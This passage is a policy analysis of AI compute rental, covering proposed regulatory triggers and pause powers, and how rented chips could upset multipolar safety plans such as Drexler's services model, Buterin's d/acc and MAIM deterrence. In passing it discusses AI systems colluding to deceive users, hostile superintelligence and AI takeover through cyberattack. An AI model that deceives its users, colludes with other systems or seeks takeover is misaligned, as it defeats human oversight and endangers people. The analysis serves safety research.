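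American law already contains a similar limit. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case licences for some advanced chips going to China if shipments of a product don't exceed 50% of the volume sold to American customers. It also requires checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The limit applies to exports, not to any one company's fleet, but it shows that an agency can write a relative limit and expect exporters to calculate it.

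For AI compute, two triggers would work well together. A customer would need approval for any new contract that took its share of the leading developers' total above 40%, counting the chips it owns and rents. It would also have to give notice of any contract that raised its share by more than 2 percentage points within a month. Both thresholds come from the warning indicators suggested for monitoring. The table applies them to the projected fleets for the end of 2026, with the renter included in the total.

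| New contract | Change in the renter's share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100e | 0% to 0.005% | Nothing, although the November rule could require a licence |
| A newcomer rents 1 million H100e | 0% to 4.7% | Notice |
| OpenAI rents 1 million H100e from outside the group | 34% to 37% | Notice |
| OpenAI rents 2.1 million H100e from outside the group | 34% to 40.2% | Notice and approval |

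The trigger should apply only to new contracts. Otherwise a developer could break the rule because a rival went bankrupt.

The rule would also need the pooled reporting described earlier. Ordinary KYC would help most here, because nobody can combine ten shell companies' accounts unless the providers have traced their owners. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. A compute rule could similarly forbid customers to divide a rental among providers to stay below the trigger.

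Finally, a regulator would need the power to pause a contract. A report on the third day of a 30-day rental would be of little use if the regulator needed two months to get a court order. One solution is a waiting period for very large rentals, like the one for large mergers in the United States, where companies must notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. That would give the regulator time to act before the customer had the chips. It would delay ordinary customers, though even Anthropic expected to need up to a month to get access to Colossus 1. Providers would also need legal protection so that customers couldn't sue them for obeying an order to wait.

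A pause can increase concentration. If a regulator suspended all of Anthropic's compute, OpenAI's share of the compute still in use would rise from 34% to about 44%. The power to pause should therefore apply only to the new contract, not to the customer's existing capacity. It should also expire after a few weeks unless a court extends it, because a government that could suspend any developer's compute might use the power to favour another developer or to make its own rental easier.

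The Bureau of Industry and Security probably couldn't do this with export controls alone. All five leading developers are American, and many of the chips they use never leave the country. Congress would have to pass a law covering domestic contracts. That law would also have to cover chip owners, since a company can recall its own chips from tenants without signing a contract.

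## Revising safety plans that rely on a balance among AI developers

Some safety plans rely on rivals, rather than a regulator, to keep any one AI developer or state in check. Such a plan needs revising if it judges the balance by the compute each party has today, because a party could soon rent much more. For example, if three developers have equal compute, one can exceed the other two combined by renting spare capacity slightly larger than its own fleet before they respond.

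*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) gives several reasons to expect a balance: greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware can grow only so fast, and the leading competitors are close together. Rental weakens the second reason because it can move existing chips to a single actor faster than anyone could build a data centre. Millidge also notes that many discussions of the economy after advanced AI assume several powers, sometimes implicitly, so a plan may depend on a balance that its designers never examined.

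### Three plans and what each needs

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects advanced AI to take the form of many services with limited tasks instead of one agent with open-ended goals. Some systems would propose answers to a question and others would criticise those answers. The systems might all agree to deceive their users, but the deception would fail if a single critic exposed it. Drexler expects this to happen if the systems are numerous, have different knowledge and goals, and can't see most of each other's actions.

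This kind of check depends on the systems being different, not on who has the most compute, so a renter can't outvote it. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler for neglecting foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Two services built on the same foundation model may make the same mistakes. A renter running 19 million copies of one open-weight model would likewise have very little variety among its systems.

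The amount of compute matters more in another part of Drexler's plan, which deals with hostile superintelligent systems. Drexler argues that a prepared world could contain them with security services that have far more resources than they should need. Designers would first test these services in exercises that favour the attacker. If they gave the simulated attacker only the compute it owned, a real attacker could suddenly rent more compute than they had prepared for.

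Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin set out a second plan in the essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restates the plan as decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that protect people, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, so that safety doesn't depend on the right people or AI systems being in charge.

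One objection that Buterin found especially compelling is that superintelligence may arrive before anyone has built these defences. He would start with legal liability for harm. If that weren't enough, governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures from three international bodies every week. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured user. He regards both measures as temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

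Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that defenders could win if they were six months behind a superintelligence with harmful goals. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but expects that making an AI safe would delay a developer by more than that. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson replies that an AI takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so a six-month delay might not matter. This is a good reply if the attacker needs factories or robots, but not if it can win with a cyberattack. Lukas Finnveden adds that if all the leading systems have harmful goals, they may cooperate against people, and a balance among them would protect nobody.

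The third plan concerns states, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that wanted to dominate the world through AI would hold back because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by force. The states don't need equal amounts of compute, but each must be able to detect a dangerous project and disable it before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

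The main criticism is that states can't observe each other well enough, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm may not be, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. A state might also mistake a rival's new national cloud service for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

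In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that a superpower would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project anyway, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into stable deterrence. They are probably right about the temptation, but a state still has to recognise the project in time. Rental makes that harder because a data centre looks the same from outside when its tenant changes. Sabotage could also harm an owner in a neutral country and all its other customers. But a state could instead ask the owner to disconnect the tenant, which is much less dangerous than a missile strike.

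| Plan | What must stay balanced | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Enough different systems to expose a deception, and more defensive resources than any attacker can gather | Whenever people rely on the answers; permanently for security |
| Buterin's defensive technology | Defence against attack, in enough fields to prevent a catastrophe | Through the years it takes to build the defences, and permanently afterwards |
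| Deterrence between states | Each state's ability to detect and disable a rival's project in time | Until the states agree on something more stable |

### Restating the assumption

Proof of work relies on a similar assumption, that honest miners have most of the hashpower. This stopped being true of Ethereum Classic on 31 July 2020, when an attacker rented hashpower from a market about as large as the network. A list of the network's miners and their shares from the day before would not have shown the threat.

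Ethereum has replaced mining with proof of stake, which gives influence over the ledger to people who deposit coins. Buterin's 2023 essay mentioned Ethereum's efforts to keep any single codebase from running more than half of this system, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik's latest blog post elaborates on his views regarding technological optimism* (2023). A similar limit on AI developers' compute would be useful, but it would also have to account for how quickly a developer below the limit could exceed it.

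The multipolar safety assumption can be restated in the same way:

*Within any period long enough to do serious harm, no party can gather more capability than the others can gather to stop it.*

If compute stands in for capability, the condition for each party is

*h* + *x*(*t*) ≤ *H* + *X*(*t* − *d*)

Here, *h* is the party's own compute and *x*(*t*) is what it can add within *t* days. *H* and *X* are the same quantities for all its rivals combined, and *d* is the number of days they take to notice and respond. A chip that moves from one side to the other must be subtracted from the total of the side it left.

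A party could also add compute without renting it, by recalling chips from its tenants, buying a competitor, or having a government order other companies to help it. Kokotajlo expects power to become concentrated during an intelligence explosion, partly through mergers. If two of three equal developers merged, they would have a two-to-one majority.

### Three developers and a spare pool

Suppose developers A, B and C have 100 units of compute each, use it equally well, and can all rent from a pool of spare chips. A exceeds B and C together when

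100 + pool > 200

A pool of more than 100 units is therefore enough if A gets all of it. With *n* equal developers, the pool must exceed the combined compute of *n* − 2 of them, so one of five developers would need to rent more than three times its own compute. With two developers, renting a single spare chip would give either one a majority, though such a small lead would hardly matter.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets have been growing about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. By renting 100 units, A would get the compute it could otherwise expect six months later. Even 41 units would put it three months ahead in compute. Kokotajlo considers a six-month lead in AI capability too large, though extra chips may not provide such a lead.

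Now suppose the pool contains 150 units and each developer can rent 10 a day. A starts first. When B and C respond, all three share the remaining units equally.

| B and C respond after | A's final total | B and C's final total | Does A get a majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 150 | 300 | No |
| 5 days | 183 | 267 | No |
| 11 days | 223 | 227 | For about two days |
| 12 days | 230 | 220 | Yes, until the leases end |
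| 15 days or more | 250 | 200 | Yes, until the leases end |

If all three start together, A can't get a majority however large the pool is. A needs a head start of more than ten days to get ahead at all, and a little over eleven to stay ahead. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but they show why a plan has to specify a response time. B and C also need a reason to rent and the money to do it. If they assume A is only preparing for a product launch, they may let it take the whole pool.

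Advance notice removes the head start. If A had to announce the rental 15 days before receiving any chips, B and C could place their own orders, and the first row would apply. If A could wait until the first day to disclose the rental, and B and C then took five days to sign contracts, the second row would apply.

Reserved options, which are paid rights to rent a certain number of chips at short notice, would also help. If B and C each held options on 25 units, A could rent at most 100 and would only equal their combined total, even if they never used the options. If they were certain to use them, options on 12.5 units each would be enough, because each unit they rented would both reduce what A could rent and add to their own total.

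But A can buy options too. With options on 130 of the 150 units, it could reach 230, while B and C together could reach only 220. A's fleet would look no larger until it used the options. Anyone measuring the balance should therefore count options as if their holders had already used them.

The late-2026 estimates are far from these thresholds. OpenAI would have needed about 6.5 million more H100e, but the rental market could probably supply only 0.2 to 2 million within a month. The rental market therefore doesn't invalidate the restated assumption, at least for compute.

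Buterin's pause might upset the balance among developers. If it reduced each of three developers from 100 units of computing power to 1, one of them could gain a majority by adding slightly more than 1 unit of exempt chips. Buterin would exempt consumer hardware, which is hard to combine for training but could run many copies of a small model. Older industrial chips without the signature system would be a bigger problem, so any pause would need a way to cover them.

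### What rivals, cloud owners and defenders can do

B and C can respond without renting anything, by moving chips from serving customers to research within days. This helps if the contest is over research. But the option deters a rival only if they are ready to use it, just as the threat of a counterattack on a blockchain deters a thief only if the victim is ready to carry it out. A developer that has never practised moving its customers' work elsewhere may need weeks rather than days.

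Cloud owners can also refuse to rent. If one company owned the whole pool of 150 units, it could stop A by itself. If fifteen companies owned 10 units each, A would need to rent from eleven of them, so five refusals would stop A. But each company would lose revenue by refusing, and none would know A's total unless they shared information.

Buterin's plan would work better if defence needs less compute than attack. If it needs half as much, B and C's 200 units could hold off 400, and A would have to rent more than 300. If defence needs twice as much, B and C could hold off only 100 units. A already has that many, so any rental would put it ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin argued that the plan can survive one field in which attackers have the advantage, because strong defences in other fields can compensate.

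The evidence on cyber defence is mixed. Drexler notes that some operating systems have mathematical proofs of security, and no amount of rented compute can break a correct proof. But most software has no such proof, and open-weight AI can already turn published security fixes into working attacks. In the discussion of Buterin's ideas, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. A plan should therefore count only defences already installed, because a better defence that arrives next year won't stop a 30-day rental.

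Rental can also restore a balance. Suppose A has 150 units of compute, B has 80 and C has 60. A has 10 more than B and C combined, but if they rent a spare pool of 30, they will have 170 between them. A ban on large rentals would preserve A's majority. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 had this kind of effect, since it gave more compute to a developer that had been smaller than OpenAI. A plan that treats every large rental as a threat could therefore protect whichever company is already ahead.

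### Whether ownership is the greater danger

Some people consider renting computing power a minor problem compared with concentrated ownership of clouds. Buterin's December 2025 essay supports a version of this view. According to MEXC's *Vitalik’s “Balance of Power* (2025), it argues that large organisations' advantages of scale have outgrown the natural limits on their power, so societies have to spread power deliberately.

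The three-developer example shows why it matters who owns the chips. Suppose there is no spare pool, but B and C each rent 40 of their 100 units from A. If A recalls those chips, it will have 180 units and its rivals will have 120 between them. Recalling just over 25 from each would be enough for a majority. A doesn't have to find a seller, outbid anyone, or return the chips after a month.

Over several years, ownership is probably a greater danger than rental, because five companies own most of the world's AI compute and a newcomer can rent very little of it. But an owner that recalled the compute it rents out would not necessarily gain a majority, as the estimates for Google showed. Rental still deserves attention because it can shift the balance within weeks without changing the ownership figures.

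### Practical changes to a plan

A government or group of developers could keep a reserve of compute for whichever parties fall behind. At the late-November price of $2.95 an hour, renting 500,000 H100s for a year would cost about $13 billion. The operator could recover some of the cost by renting the chips to universities and companies on spot terms and taking them back in an emergency. The main objection is that whoever controls the reserve could give it all to one developer, so rules set before any emergency would have to limit each party's share. Dividing the reserve among several operators would make it harder to misuse but slower to activate.

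Notice periods are much less burdensome. Developers could agree to tell each other about any rental above a certain size two weeks before it starts, without waiting for a law on concentration. A rival might use those two weeks to rent the same chips and block the deal, and customers would wait longer for a service that needed more capacity. Between hostile states, an announcement could provoke the sabotage threatened under MAIM, or it might reassure them, since a state is less likely to attack a commercial project it already knows about. A state wouldn't announce a secret military project, so a plan for states can't depend on notice alone.

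Mutual reporting would let each party check the restated condition for itself. The reports should cover chips in use, options, and capacity that an owner could recall. Hendrycks and colleagues favour transparency and inspections between states, but AI Frontiers warns that watching a rival's progress differs little from stealing its secrets. A list of data centres would also identify targets for attack. Companies that shared capacity figures could find it easier to fix prices. An independent body that published only totals, as suggested for providers' reports, would reduce both problems, but every party would have to trust that body and the figures the others gave it.

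Limits on owners' right to recall rented chips would protect tenants from owners that compete with them. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic require 90 days' notice after an initial period, and a safety plan could make such terms standard. But owners would lose flexibility and might decide not to rent to competitors at all. Smaller developers would suffer first because they depend most on rented chips.

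A strict limit could also stop an owner from cutting off a tenant whose AI was doing serious harm. One solution is to let the owner disconnect the tenant immediately but bar the owner from using the chips for its own models for several months. In the example where B and C each rent 40 units from A, disconnecting them would leave A with 100 units against their 120. Without the ban, A would have 180. The chips would sit idle or go to customers who don't compete with A, and somebody would have to check that A wasn't secretly using them.
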